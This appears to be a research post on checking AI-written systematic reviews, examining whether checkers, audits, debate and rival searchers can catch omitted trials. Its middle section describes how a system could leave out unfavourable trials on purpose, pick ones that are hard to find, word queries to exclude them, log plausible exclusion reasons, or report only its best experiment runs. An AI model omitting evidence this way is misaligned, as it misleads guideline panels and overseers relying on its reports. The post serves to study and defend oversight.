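Christiano's argument that a fair chance of detection is enough works best over many reviews. Suppose a system leaves out one important trial in each of 50 reviews, and a checker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that the checker finds none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the checker would almost certainly discover the habit. But the checker would still miss about 45 of the trials, and a guideline panel that relies on a single review has only a 10% chance of learning about the omission before it acts.

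A rival AI can raise that chance by naming missing trials. In a debate over whether a review is complete, the attacker can win by producing one eligible trial that the review missed, while the defender has no equally convincing evidence to offer. But if the attacker finds nothing, the judge can't conclude that the review is complete, because another attacker might have found a missing trial. OSVerify has the same limit with errors that no model proposes.

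Human reviews also miss studies, so it would be unfair to reject a machine-made review just because nobody can prove it complete. If it finds more of the eligible studies than a human team would, readers are probably better off with it. But different human teams make partly different mistakes. Thousands of reviews from the same model may all miss the same kinds of trial, which would make later reviews less likely to correct earlier ones.

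Cheap machine search is the most promising way to make checking a review take less work than redoing it. One commenter on Wentworth's first post points out that checking a complete list can't take more work than generating it, because the checker can generate the list again and compare. If a machine can search for a few dollars, it can repeat the search for a few dollars more. In the earlier example with several rival searchers, people needed about 24 hours to judge the candidates, versus 184 hours to search and screen by hand.

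The commenter assumes a method that always generates the full list, but no literature search does that. Easier searching therefore greatly reduces the work of improving a review, but doesn't make it equally easy to show that the review is complete.

### When a system leaves evidence out on purpose

A system might omit trials deliberately if, for example, its training had rewarded clear positive findings. It wouldn't have to omit many. In the earlier pooling example, hiding three unfavourable trials kept the result significant. The system could also choose to omit trials that are hard to find or have vague abstracts.

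Leike argues that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor working at its full ability should catch an agent of similar size. Omission is a difficult case for that argument, because an agent can leave out a trial with almost no effort, but the monitor has to search to detect the gap.

The random audit of excluded records detects deliberate omissions better than most methods, because its chance of sampling a hidden trial doesn't depend on which trials the system hid. This works only if the checker draws the sample after the system has committed to its exclusions, and gets the records directly from the database. The person rescreening must also recognise the trial as eligible, which would be harder if the system had hidden trials that look ineligible. The audit can't find a trial that the system worded its query to exclude, so the checker should also write a separate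 query.

Rival searchers and low-effort repeat searches still help if they are independent of the system under review. The searchers need their own access to the databases and a reward for finding missing trials. Another copy of the same model might have learned the same bias toward positive findings. The system's own exclusion log is much less useful, because the system can write a plausible reason for each rejection.

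The argument from repeated detection holds only in part. The checker would still find some of the hidden trials, but each would look like an ordinary oversight, so evidence of intent would have to come from a pattern. If half of all eligible trials have unfavourable results and the checker finds six missed trials, the probability that all six are unfavourable by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Even that pattern could arise because unfavourable trials are harder to find.

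Comparing machine-made reviews with human ones doesn't help against deliberate omission. Past human recall gives some idea of how many trials reviewers miss by accident, but a system that chooses which trials to leave out can do more damage with fewer omissions.

Researchers have done little to test checkers against this kind of behaviour. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for testing oversight methods, does not cover errors designed to evade detection, which it leaves to future work. Leike suggests planting flaws in good work and training models to introduce subtle ones, but warns that planted flaws are hard to make realistic.

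A researcher could delete a trial from a finished review, recalculate the results, and measure how often checkers notice. This would probably overstate how well they notice missing trials, because the original search found every trial that gets deleted. A harder test would let a model choose which trials to delete and reward it when the checkers fail to notice the deletions.

### From reviews to other research

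The ratios in the table are specific to a review with 10,000 records and 50 included trials, but the same difficulty arises wherever a result depends on a claim that something is absent. In the discussion under his 2024 post, Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of software. The buyer can try out its features, but would find it much harder to establish that the code has no security holes.

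Reviews are in some ways an easy case. Most of the evidence is public, so a rival can look for it without the system's cooperation, and people can usually agree on whether a named trial is eligible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses research tasks where neither is guaranteed and where human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. As one remedy, it considers breaking such tasks into parts that people can supervise more easily. That should work well for the claims in a research report, but it is less likely to reveal an objection that nobody thought of, because no part of the report contains it.

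In mathematics, checking can catch omissions too. Anthropic has announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. If a proof left out a necessary case, Lean would reject it, because the theorem's statement determines what the proof has to cover. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but doesn't have to search for missing steps.

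When an AI runs experiments, the difficulty of finding omitted results depends on whether every run was recorded. A system that tries 40 versions of an experiment and reports the best three has left out 37 results, which outsiders can't find in a public database. If the computers automatically record every run, and the system can't edit the record, a checker can compare the full list of 40 with the report. Without such a record, the checker may have no way to learn that the other 37 runs took place.
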